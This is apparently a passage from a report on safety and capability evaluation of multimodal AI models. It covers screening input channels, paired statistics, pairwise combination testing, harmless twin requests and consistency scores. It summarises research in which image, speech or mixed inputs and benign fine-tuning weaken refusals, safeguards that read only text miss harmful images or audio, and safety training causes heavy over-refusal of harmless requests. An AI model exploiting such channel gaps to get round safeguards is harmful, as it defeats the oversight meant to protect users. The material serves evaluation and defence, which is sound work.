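| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The correction for images was essential, because without it Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. The method also worked on video, though unevenly. It raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for unsafe video requests from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%. It also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a general test of image understanding from 50.8% to 38.2%.

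These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that picture safety is diffuse, because a model can recognise danger in pictures through many weak signals and still refuse through the same mechanism it uses for text. D'Incà and colleagues amplified the weak signals, and Li and colleagues reduced refusals of harmful pictures by silencing text neurons.

### Speech, and danger outside the words

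The same explanation fits speech if the danger is in the words. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a test of speech models with matched text and audio, found that models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Models did much worse when the risk came from who was speaking or what was happening around them. The paper traced these failures to models missing the cue, or hearing it but not acting on it or not knowing the right response.

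This is some evidence that not every untrained channel is weak. A spoken sentence has the same words as a typed one, so a model that understands speech well can apply what it learned from text. But it may have seen few training examples of refusing a request because of a voice or a background sound.

The internal signals for speech aren't identical to those for text. *SARSteer* (2025) failed to derive a refusal direction for the Qwen2-Audio model from spoken requests, so its method takes the refusal signal from text instead.

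A model can also recognize a harmful request without refusing it. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on harmless audio made models stop refusing harmful requests, although they could still detect the harmful content. A developer who adds speech to a model could therefore weaken its refusals without using any harmful data. A safety instruction in the prompt brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero, so the models could still refuse.

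### Knowledge that doesn't cross between words and pictures

A related failure affects models that produce images as well as text. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings failed to meet about 6% of the requirements for an accurate poster, while the descriptions failed to meet 45%.

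The same effect appeared in two open-weight models trained to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories, but did little better than guessing when asked about the same features in words. The training had changed only the language model, not the image components, so the knowledge was in the part that also writes text.

Aerni and colleagues then tested how this affects refusals, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for prohibited content. They taught Janus-Pro to associate a rare phrase with such pictures, then trained it to refuse typed requests for them. It refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase. Because both kinds of request were typed, the result is partly an ordinary failure to recognise a synonym. The rates also varied considerably between training runs. A control in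 which the model had also learned the phrase's meaning in words would make the result more convincing. Still, the model could generate the prohibited pictures from the phrase, and its refusal training mostly didn't carry over to those requests.

### What retraining fixes

Adding more channels to the training data would solve the problem if missing examples were its only cause. Pan and colleagues tested this on MiniCPM-o 2.6, one of the models that gave many more harmful answers to mixed inputs than to typed ones. They trained separate copies on two text-only datasets and two datasets that combine images and text. The table gives harmful answers as a percentage of the requests each model understood.

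| Training data | Typed text | Picture of words, with text | Speech, with text | Picture of words and speech, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard (image and text) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL (image and text) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

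Text-only training on HH-Harmless carried over in part, reducing harmful answers by about 63% for typed requests and 35% for pictures of words. Training on VLGuard reduced them just as much for typed requests and much more in every other channel, including speech, which VLGuard doesn't contain. Shayegani and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, in which training on the less familiar form improved safety on both. The datasets differ in content and training method as well as channel, so the channel may not explain all of the difference.

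To control for content, Pan and colleagues converted the HH-Harmless and VLGuard datasets into four forms each, as text, images with text, speech with text, and all three together. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each version. Training on the form used in the test worked slightly better than training on the original data. But the improvement was smallest for the combination of all three, even when the training data matched it, so a lack of matching examples is only part of the problem. Pan and colleagues think that combined inputs require harder reasoning about safety. The model's tendency to write less reasoning in response to images may also contribute.

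Retraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Yousaf and colleagues measured this on LLaVA-CoT, using harmless requests that contain a sensitive-looking word or image. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded and the percentage of these harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.1 | 30.7 |
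| VLGuard | 0.5 | 97.4 |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8 | 71.7 |
| MSR-Align | 11.7 | 59.6 |
| The model's own guided answers | 1.7 | 55.9 |

VLGuard, which looked effective on MiniCPM-o, made LLaVA-CoT refuse almost every harmless but borderline request. The best trade-off came from examples that LLaVA-CoT wrote itself, guided towards safe reasoning and a safe answer, but even these nearly doubled its over-refusal. One explanation, from *Safety Mirage* (2025), is that some words appear in a safety dataset mostly beside refusals, so the model learns to refuse when it sees them, without judging the request.

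Harmless examples can limit refusals of harmless questions, but they may need to cover each form too. After training that included harmless examples of both written answers and boxes, Shayegani and colleagues' model refused 24.7% of harmless but sensitive-looking questions, up from 15.3% before training. When they trained it without any of the safety examples with written answers, it refused 55.0%.

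### Safeguards that read only words

Separate safeguards can have the same blind spot if they receive only part of the input. Aerni and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes training images whose captions mention nudity. Explicit images whose captions don't mention it stay in the training data, and the model can learn from them.

D'Incà and colleagues describe a similar weakness in ECSO, a method that asks a model to check its own answer and rewrite it if it is unsafe. ECSO leaves out the image during the check. On jailbreaks that use pictures, ECSO changed the share of safe responses by 5 percentage points or less for four of five models. But it raised Molmo2's share from 41.0% to 91.3%, presumably because the danger was often clear from the answer alone.

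For speech, the equivalent is a classifier that reads a transcript, as in the chained voice arrangement that OpenAI describes to developers. The transcripts in *VoxSafeBench*'s hardest cases were checked to be harmless, so a transcript classifier would have nothing to flag. Activation classifiers don't rely on a transcript, but if they are trained mainly on typed requests, they may have the problem that D'Incà and colleagues had to correct, where images as a group resembled requests to refuse.

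## How should evaluators choose which channels to test?

Evaluators should list every channel a user can reach, compare those channels on a small set of paired items, and test the strongest ones in depth. Text will often be the strongest, but evaluators can't know that without a comparison. The table gives a five-step procedure. Most of its methods are established, but using them to choose input channels is a proposal rather than accepted practice.

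| Step | What evaluators do | Established or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| List | Write down every channel a user can reach, including files, tool results and a second model that describes images | Proposed |
| Match | Mark the channels that each harmful task would naturally use | Proposed, as an extension of ordinary threat modelling |
| Screen | Give the model a small set of paired items in every channel | Paired testing is established; using it to pick channels is proposed |
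| Test in depth | Put full elicitation effort into the strongest channels and score them on fresh items | Established |
| Combine | Check mixtures of channels with pairwise combination testing | Established for software; proposed for input channels |

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers some reason to consider input channels when choosing what to test. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the ability to process text, images, audio and video, and access to other AI models, among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also requires evaluations to match how people are expected to use the model, including inside other products, but leaves developers to work out what that means for each channel.

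### Listing what users can reach

Evaluators should start by listing the channels each product accepts, because the same model may accept audio in one product and only text in another. Some inputs never reach the model. In tests for the *Modality Maturity Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not accept 8.0% of the inputs and Claude Opus 4.6 could not accept 37.0%. The index's pass rate counts these as failures, so an evaluator who looks only at that score might mistake a rejected file for a lack of ability.

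A rejected file doesn't close the channel to a determined user, who can often get the same information in by another route. The list should therefore record how each kind of input reaches the model:

- directly, as an upload or a recording
- through software around the model, such as a speech transcriber or a program that opens data files
- as a tool result, such as a screenshot the model takes while it works
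- through a second model that turns the input into text

Tool results are an input channel that evaluators can easily overlook. A user may type the whole request, but if the model then takes a screenshot of a web page, the information it needs to answer arrives as an image. A test with the same typed request but no tools wouldn't cover that image input.

### Matching channels to tasks

For each harmful task, evaluators should ask what the person attempting it would have in front of them. This would be code for someone looking for a software flaw, or a dish, a gel or an instrument reading for someone whose experiment has failed. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what people see in laboratory work. Its 756 questions on organic synthesis and materials science use photographs, microscope images, spectra and instrument screens from real laboratory records.

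A question may include an image that isn't needed to answer it. To check for this, Li and colleagues replaced the images in 100 questions with images from the wrong experiments. The average score of eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, so the models were evidently using the images. But part of the drop may have come from the wrong images misleading the models, rather than from missing information. Running the questions with no image would separate the two effects.

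The natural channel also depends on the user. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors differ in expertise, computing resources and skill at getting good answers from a model. A novice may have to attach a photo because they don't know which detail matters, whereas an expert could describe the relevant detail in a sentence.

Natural channels should stay in the final test even if the model does badly in them, because they show what a typical user would get. Tasks with no faithful text version can't go into a screen that includes text, so they should go straight to the in-depth test in their original form.

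### A worked comparison of text and images

Suppose a model attempts 200 paired items, once as text and once as images, with these invented results:

| | Solved from the image | Not solved from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from the text | 82 | 18 |
| Not solved from the text | 34 | 66 |

The model scores 50% on text (100 of 200) and 58% on images (116 of 200). Its any-channel score is 67% (134 of 200). If the capability threshold is 55%, the image and any-channel scores exceed it, but the text score does not. A developer that tested only text would conclude that the model fell short.

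McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, shows whether the 8-point difference could easily be luck. It ignores the 148 items with the same result in both channels and looks only at the 52 where the results differ. If the model were equally good in both channels, these would split about evenly, 26 each way. They actually split 34 to 18, which gives

χ² = (34 − 18)² / (34 + 18) = 4.92

and a p-value of about 0.03. A split at least this uneven would therefore happen about 3% of the time by chance. The Python library *evalci* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version when at least 25 items differ, which here gives χ² = 4.33 and a p-value of about 0.04. With fewer than 25 it calculates the probability exactly.

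Pairing makes a large difference to this result. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 200 questions, the same 8-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.11. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared models on public leaderboards and found that the usual formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired formula.

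Two hundred pairs are still too few to detect a gap of this size reliably. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the difference between the two results on one item. It equals the share of items with different results minus δ², so here it is 0.26 − 0.08² = 0.2536. The formula gives 311 pairs. Leaving out the small δ² correction gives 319, so roughly 320 is a sensible target. With 200 pairs, the chance of detecting a true 8-point gap is only about 61%.

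Evaluators should choose δ before they see any results. In the example, the text score is 5 points below the threshold, so a 5-point gap would be enough to change the conclusion. Detecting that gap would take about 810 pairs if the same share of items differed, far more than the 322 questions in the original VCT. Items that share a photo or an experiment provide less information than independent ones. When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject, the number of neighbouring leaderboard ranks that the data could not reliably separate rose from four to six out of nine.

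McNemar's test compares the channels with each other, not with the threshold. The image score of 58% has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 65%, so the model's true accuracy could be below the 55% threshold. If the true accuracy is 58%, a test would need about 2,100 items to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 55%. Very few dangerous capability tests are that large. When a threshold falls inside the interval, it seems wiser for a developer to treat it as possibly crossed than to wait for proof.

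### Correcting the any-channel score for extra attempts

The any-channel score of 67% gives the model two attempts at each question. With another try at the images, the model might have solved some of the 18 items it solved only as text. A fair comparison would allow two attempts in the stronger channel and count an item as solved if either attempt succeeds. Evaluators often score repeated attempts this way, but using such a score as the baseline for several channels is part of the proposal.

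Let p(text) and p(image) be the model's chances of solving a given item on one attempt in each channel, and suppose the attempts are independent. The any-channel score then exceeds the score for two image attempts by the average, over all items, of

(1 − p(image)) × (p(text) − p(image))

If a model is as likely to succeed with text as with images on every item, testing text after images adds no more than a second attempt with images would. It adds more only when there are enough items on which the model often fails with images and has a better chance with text.

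The example doesn't contain enough information to tell how much of the 67% any-channel score comes from switching channels rather than from a second attempt. If the model always gave the same result on the same image, two image attempts would still score 58%. If it had an independent 58% chance of solving each item on each attempt, they would score 1 − 0.42² = 82%. Because 67% lies between these, the evaluator has to run the images a second time to find out. If that raised the image score to 66%, switching channels would account for one point of the 67%.

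### Confirming the strongest channel on fresh items

Picking the highest of several scores also exaggerates ability, because chance is likely to have raised that score. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% in each of four channels and attempts 80 items in each. If the scores varied independently, the highest would average almost 56%, enough to cross the 55% threshold. With paired items the scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

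Evaluators can solve this by using one set of items to choose the channel and another to score the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that nine countries and the EU agreed on, recommends this for every elicitation choice. It suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, with no overlap.

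Those proportions don't suit a comparison of channels. With 400 paired items, they would leave about 100 for the final score, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items for exploration and tuning is usually what matters. Using 80 pairs for the screen and 320 for the final test would fit the worked example better.

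A screen of 80 pairs would reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more if the results differed on about a quarter of the items, as in the example. Evaluators should drop only the channels that are far behind, and keep two or three if the scores are close. Before dropping a channel, they should read some of the failed answers from it, because asking for step-by-step working has raised some models' image scores by tens of points.

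Testing several channels also increases the chance of a false alarm. Four channels allow six pairwise comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.008. The p-value of 0.03 in the example would no longer be significant. Evaluators don't need this correction if they name one comparison in advance, or if they use the screen only to choose one comparison and then test it on the fresh items.

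The in-depth test should give each surviving channel its own elicitation effort, because a prompt tuned on typed questions and reused for images would favour text. Under the network's guidance, scoring should be the same for every output, but prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to find a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training computation would. Putting all that effort into text could easily make channels appear to differ when they don't.

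### Testing mixtures of channels

Models sometimes fail only when input channels are mixed, as Qwen2.5-VL-32B did when a mathematics problem was in a picture and the instruction was typed. Screening each channel alone would miss such a failure, but covering every mixture would require many more tests.

Suppose a user can give the instruction in three ways (typed, spoken or written in an image), supply the material in four (text, image, audio or data file) and use three products (a chat app, a voice app or a developer interface). That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations. Pairwise testing, an established method for finding software faults, requires only that every pair of choices appear together at least once. There are 33 pairs, and 12 runs can cover them all:

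| Material | Typed instruction | Spoken instruction | Instruction in an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Chat app | Voice app | Developer interface |
| Image | Voice app | Developer interface | Chat app |
| Audio | Developer interface | Chat app | Voice app |
| Data file | Chat app | Voice app | Developer interface |

Each cell is one run, meaning a set of items tested in that combination. Every material appears with every instruction and every product, and every instruction appears with every product. This takes at least 12 runs, because the four materials and three instructions make 12 pairs. If a product doesn't allow one of these combinations, evaluators need to cover that combination's other pairs in different runs.

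The saving in runs grows with the number of factors. Adding reasoning effort as a factor, with low, medium and high options, would raise the number of combinations to 108, but 12 runs could still cover every pair. Extra options within a factor add more runs than extra factors do, so NIST, the US standards agency, advises keeping the number of options per factor below about ten. NIST's free ACTS software generates the runs.

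The method is based on studies that NIST carried out between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains that one or two factors caused most of the software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. NIST has not seen a failure that required more than six. It also warns that testing only pairs of factors is not enough, and that even stronger versions of the method can't guarantee finding every defect.

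The 12 runs leave 24 of the 36 combinations untested. If a model failed only when someone gave a spoken instruction about an image in the chat app, these runs would miss the failure. With three factors, covering every three-way combination requires all 36 runs. Three-way effects may well matter for AI models, since many of the models in Pan and colleagues' tests gave the most harmful answers when they received text, sound and pictures together.

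NIST's evidence also comes from ordinary software, where a given input usually triggers a fault either every time or never. A model's answers to the same input vary, so each run needs enough items to estimate a rate. Forty items per run would be enough to notice a collapse like Qwen2.5-VL-32B's, but not a loss of a few points. Evaluators also have to list a factor, such as image resolution or the order of messages in a conversation, for the runs to vary it systematically.

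### Finding out why a channel scores lower

A low image score could mean that the model misread the picture or couldn't solve the problem. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) offer a good way to tell these apart in *ChemArgus*. They gave multimodal models difficult chemistry problems in three forms: with the original images, with descriptions written by the benchmark's creators, and with access to a separate image reader, Qwen3-VL, that turns pictures into text. Two other models took only the two text-based forms. Scores are the percentage of available marks a model earned when answering a whole problem in one go.

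| Model | Original images | Written descriptions | Image reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5 | 46.5 | 33.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3 | 36.0 | 27.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 32.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3 | 26.2 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 23.2 | 29.8 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 25.0 | 36.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 23.5 | 52.0 |

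The difference between the first two columns shows how much a model gains when a person has described the image in text. Claude Opus 5 gained 7.7 points from the descriptions, so it could do some of the chemistry it failed to do from images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained nothing, which suggests that difficulty reading the images didn't limit its score. Three of the seven models that accept images did better with the original images, but by 2.0 points at most, and the table has only one run for each model and form, so those three show no clear gap.

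Each description states what a competent reader would extract from the picture, so its writer has already decided what matters. The gap between the image and description scores therefore reflects more than the channel, although Guo and colleagues say that it measures the channel alone because both forms carry the same content. The image score is more relevant for a person who can't read the picture.

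The comparison also depends on how much of the problem the model gets at once. When Claude Opus 5 answered one part at a time and was given the correct result of the previous part, its score with images, which had been lower than its score with descriptions, rose to 64.9%, while its score with descriptions stayed almost the same at 61.7%. Screening with short questions might therefore pick the wrong channel for a test with long tasks.

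A second design keeps the pictures and gives the model extra help. *Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 235 questions about scientific papers, which drew on nine figure panels on average. The models answered with captions only, with the figures, with the figures plus experts' statements of the relevant evidence, and with the figures plus tools for cropping and enlarging them. The tools raised average accuracy by 4.5 points, while the experts' statements raised it by 19.1 to 37.0 points.

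With the figures alone, models found at least one relevant part of a figure in 62.1% of runs but found all of them in only 12.7%, so small print was evidently not the main obstacle. The evidence statements may also have reduced the reasoning required, because they identified which evidence mattered. Even with them, the best model answered only 69.1% of the hardest questions correctly. Testing models with captions, with figures, and with figures plus evidence statements would be useful for laboratory troubleshooting, where evaluators can't always write a fair text version.

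### A second model as an input channel

Evaluators may need to test even text-only models with images, because a user can have another model read the images and pass on the contents as text. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 took no images in the chemistry tests, but with the image reader, GLM-5.2 scored 52.0%, close to the 53.8% that Claude Opus 5 scored from the original images. Image tests matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can connect to an image reader on their own computer.

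GLM-5.2 scored 28.5 points higher with an automatic reader than with descriptions that people wrote for the purpose, which is puzzling. GLM-5.2 could decide when and how to use the reader, so it may have obtained details that the descriptions left out. The reader, Qwen3-VL, is itself a capable language model and may also have solved some of the chemistry. Neither possibility explains why Claude Opus 5 lost 15.4 points with the same reader. Another run would show whether the gain is real, and testing the reader alone would show how much of the chemistry it can do.

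Even when a model accepts images, it can also score higher through the chain. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 31.1% with the reader and 23.2% from the images, and Kimi K3 scored 32.3% and 27.5%. The other five models scored the same or lower with the reader. Evaluators therefore can't predict a chain's score from either of its models alone.

Testing every possible pair of image reader and text model is impractical. A reasonable compromise is to choose the strongest image reader the likely user could get and test three conditions: the reader alone, the text model with written descriptions, and the two together. If the pair does much better than either alone, the evaluator has found a capability that separate tests would miss. The developer of a text-only model should repeat these tests when a much better reader appears, even if the text model hasn't changed.

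### Practical support in Inspect

Evaluators can use Inspect, evaluation software from the AI Security Institute, to send models not only text but also images, audio, video and PDFs, though support varies by model provider. According to the institute's *Multimodal* guide, Google's models can receive all four of these formats, OpenAI's and Mistral's can receive images, audio and PDFs, and Anthropic's can receive images and PDFs. The only OpenAI model the guide lists for audio is an old preview version of GPT-4o, so testing speech with a current OpenAI model may require extra software.

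An Inspect dataset stores each question as a list of parts, such as a line of text followed by an image file. An evaluator can therefore create paired items by swapping one part and keeping the rest the same. Inspect's guide describes no special type for tables, chemical notation or genetic sequences, so an evaluator would enter these as text or as files for a tool to open.

Image detail and the format of media files could distort a comparison between channels. Some providers let evaluators choose low or high image detail, and Inspect sets this to automatic by default. Evaluators should fix the setting and report it, since low resolution can reduce accuracy. Inspect also requires any image, sound or video that a tool produces during a test to be embedded in the message as data, not given as a link or file path. Evaluators testing screenshots have to convert them first, or a technical error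 could look like a weakness with images.

Inspect keeps images and recordings in its logs unless the evaluator turns this off. Keeping them is worthwhile because someone can later check that the model received the right picture.

### The case for testing only text

The best argument against this approach is its cost. A text-only test with 400 items requires 400 answers. Screening four channels with 80 pairs and testing two of them with 320 pairs requires 960, plus the combination runs. Long tasks with tools can be expensive to run even once. Writing faithful pairs probably costs even more, because an expert has to check that both versions contain the same information. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it is an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritize.

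Testing text first can reduce the cost. If a model crosses the threshold on text, evaluators can skip the search for the strongest channel and spend the money on testing safeguards. If the model falls just short on text, as in the worked example, another channel could put it over the threshold, so evaluators should run the full procedure on the other channels.

A model whose text score is far below the threshold needs less testing in other channels, but still needs some. GPT-5.2 once scored about 25 points higher on research papers given as page images than as text, and GLM-5.2 gained slightly more from the image reader. Both results are doubtful, but they suggest that a text score 10 points below the threshold isn't a safe margin, while 40 points probably is. These margins apply only to tasks with a faithful text version, and only if evaluators made a serious attempt at elicitation when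 testing in text.

Another argument for text-only testing is that models usually do best with text. The evidence mostly supports this for questions made entirely of words, and in the chemistry tests no model scored more than 3.2 points higher with the original images than with the written descriptions. This is a good reason to start with text and keep the screening test small. For a test like ExploitBench, where attackers would work with code anyway, it may be reason enough to skip images and speech.

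The argument is much weaker for tasks that begin with a photo and have no faithful text version. It also depends on the ranking of channels staying the same from one model to the next, but a developer can change that ranking with a single round of fine-tuning. Evaluators could check whether the ranking holds by running a small screening test on each major model.

Developers that still test only text should say so and explain why. *Eval Factsheets* notes that the choice of channel affects which systems a test can include, how difficult the test is and how well it reflects real use. A system card could include a short table listing each channel users can reach, whether the developer tested it and, if not, why the developer expects the model to be weaker there.

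## How should refusals be checked for consistency across channels?

Evaluators should send a model the same harmful requests in every channel, along with harmless requests on the same subjects, and report the channel where it does worst. A consistency score alone isn't enough, because a model that gives harmful answers in every channel scores as highly consistent. The test has six steps:

1. Prepare each harmful request in every channel, with its meaning unchanged.
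2. Prepare a harmless twin of each request, on the same subject and in the same channels.
3. Check separately that the model understood each input.
4. Record whether the system around the model blocked the request, whether the model refused it, and whether the response contained harmful content.
5. Repeat each request several times, and test all the channels in the same few days.
6. Report the results for each channel separately before calculating any average.

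### Harmless twins and blank images

A high refusal rate can mean that a model recognises danger or that it refuses anything on a sensitive subject. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests both as text and as images, but refuses 5% of closely matched harmless requests as text and 60% as images. It refuses harmful requests at the same rate in both channels, but it is much worse at distinguishing them from harmless ones when they are presented as images.

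Each harmful request and its harmless twin need to be closely matched. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a test of models that generate video with sound, rewrites each harmful request to remove the harm but keep the context and the people and things it mentions. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) pairs the same typed prompt with images containing harmful or harmless instructions, but its example of a harmless instruction is for baking a cake. A model could distinguish that from a request about weapons by the subject alone.

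Harmless test requests are most informative when they sound risky. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 1,319 such requests alongside 655 harmful ones. Models refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of the harmless requests when they were presented as plain text, depending on the model and settings, which left room to detect either a rise or a fall in refusals.

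The same study sends every request in five ways: alone, with a blank white image, with an everyday photo, with one of twenty photos in rotation, and with neutral filler text. None of the requests mentions an image. The blank image shows whether the mere presence of an image changes refusals, and the filler text helps show whether a longer input does.

This control matters because adding any image, even a blank one, changes how often some models refuse. In Li and colleagues' tests of ten vision-language models, adding a blank image to typed harmful requests raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 85.6% to 95.6% and lowered GLM-4.1V's from 79.2% to 71.8%. Without the control, an evaluator could wrongly attribute such a change to what an image shows.

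Audio requests need their own matched typed versions. *AOR-Bench* (2026) covers recordings in which the words sound harmful but the background noise reveals an innocent situation. The typed version has to describe that noise, because a transcript of the words alone would be a different and more suspicious request.

### Labelling the responses

Refusals and harmful content need separate labels, because a response can contain neither, or can begin with a refusal and then give the harmful details anyway.

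In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sent 1,400 spoken harmful requests to two open-weight models and sorted the responses into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with warnings, and harmful answers. Among the requests it understood, Phi-4 refused 50.0%, answered 39.6% harmlessly, and gave risky or harmful answers to 9.9%. Counting every non-refusal as a failure would have given a failure rate of about 50% instead of 10%.

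Aloufi and colleagues count risky answers with warnings as unsafe, which is sensible because the user still gets the information. But two yes-or-no labels, like those in Omni-SafetyBench, can describe a response that refuses and then helps, which a single label can't.

They also report that safety declined by about 31% from text to audio for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. These are relative declines, so 31% could mean a fall from 90% to 62% or from 10% to 7%. Evaluators should also publish the rate in each channel.

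### The formulas in Omni-SafetyBench

Pan and colleagues calculate two rates for each of Omni-SafetyBench's 24 input forms:

H = understood requests with a harmful answer / all understood requests

R = understood requests that the model refused / all understood requests

The Safety-score combines the two:

Safety-score = (1 − H)(1 + 0.5R) / 1.5

Refusals can outweigh harmful answers in the combined score, even though the factor of 0.5 is meant to make refusals matter less. A model that never refuses and always gives safe advice scores 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. A model that gives harmful answers to 26% of requests and refuses the other 74% scores 0.74 × 1.37 / 1.5 = 0.68. The second model is more dangerous but scores higher, so evaluators should always publish H and R beside the combined score.

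The consistency score measures how much the Safety-score varies between forms:

consistency = exp(−5σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the 24 Safety-scores. Gemini 3 Flash has a consistency score of 0.57, so σ = −ln(0.57) / 5, or about 0.11. Its Safety-scores therefore typically differ by about 0.11 from their average of 0.71, and the lowest is 0.49.

| Model | Consistency | Average Safety-score | Lowest Safety-score |
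|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-IO2 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Unified-IO2 has the highest consistency score of all 11 models and the lowest average Safety-score, because it gives harmful answers at a high rate in every form. Pan and colleagues therefore plot consistency against average safety, and classify Unified-IO2 as "consistently risky".

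A developer could also raise a model's consistency score by making its safest channel less safe. A model that refused everything would get perfect scores for both safety and consistency, because neither formula includes harmless requests.

Gemini 3 Pro's published consistency score of 0.79 also looks too high. Given its average Safety-scores for one, two and three channels and its lowest score, the consistency score could be at most 0.76.

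### The worst channel and the requests that flip

The most useful single result is the harmful-answer rate in the worst channel, because a user can choose that channel. Evaluators should report over-refusal in the same channel beside it. Otherwise a developer could improve the main result by making the model refuse every image.

Rates alone can still hide differences between channels. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests as text and as images, with these invented results:

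| | Harmful answer to the image | No harmful answer to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to the text | 5 | 15 |
| No harmful answer to the text | 15 | 65 |

The harmful-answer rate is 20% in both channels, so McNemar's test would show no difference. But the outcome differs between channels for 30 of the 100 requests, and a user who tried both channels would get harmful answers to 35.

Some of these flips would happen without any change of channel, because models don't always give the same response to the same request. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, two typed attempts would differ for 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of requests. The 30% in the example would then be no evidence that the channel matters. If two typed attempts differed for only 8% of requests, and two image attempts did too, most of the flips would come from the change of channel. Evaluators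 therefore need to repeat the test within each channel to know how many flips to expect by chance.

### What conditioning on understanding hides

Pan and colleagues exclude misunderstood requests, which can leave a different set of requests in each channel and create a false difference between channels.

Suppose a model understands all 100 typed requests and gives harmful answers to 15 of them. It understands only 60 of the same requests as pictures and gives harmful answers to 12 of those, or 20%. The picture rate is 5 percentage points higher, but the two rates cover different sets of requests. If 13 of the 15 harmful typed answers were to the 60 requests it understood as pictures, the typed rate on those requests was 22%, slightly higher than the picture rate. The apparent difference came from the 40 requests that the model couldn't read as pictures, 38 of which it handled safely as text.

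Evaluators should compare two channels on the requests the model understood in both. They should also report how many requests it understood in each channel, which Pan and colleagues' main results table doesn't show. Counting only requests the model understood in all 24 forms would be too strict, because it might leave only the simplest ones.

The check can also mislead, because a model that can describe a picture when asked may still overlook a detail in it when answering a request. Blocked inputs need their own category, because recording them as failures to understand would remove successful blocks from both H and R.

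### How much does a result of no failures prove?

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may still give some in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in 100 requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. With no failures in 972 requests, it could be as high as about 0.3%. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 requests without a failure.

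These limits apply to one channel at a time, so testing 972 typed requests doesn't establish a limit for spoken ones. If a model had no failures on 972 requests in each of 24 forms, an evaluator could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.6% in all 24 forms at once. When results include only the requests a model understood, n is the number it understood. A model that understood 400 of the 972 requests and had no failures on them could still have a failure rate as high as 0.75% on requests it understands.

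Repeating the same requests doesn't increase n, the number of distinct requests. Ten attempts at each of 100 requests show how reliably the model handles those 100, but the upper limit on the failure rate for new requests stays near 3%. That limit also applies only to the kind of request sampled, so a clean result on plainly worded fraud requests wouldn't rule out failures on biology requests or jailbreaks.

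### Refusals by the model and blocks by the system

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured model-level and system-level refusals separately for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. It counted a refusal as system-level when the service returned an error or nothing, and as model-level when the model wrote that it wouldn't help.

When the task called for a written answer, GPT-5's refusals came mostly from the model, while Gemini 2.5's came mostly from the system. When the task called for a picture, all refusals in both products came from the system. The open-weight models in the study showed no working safety filters.

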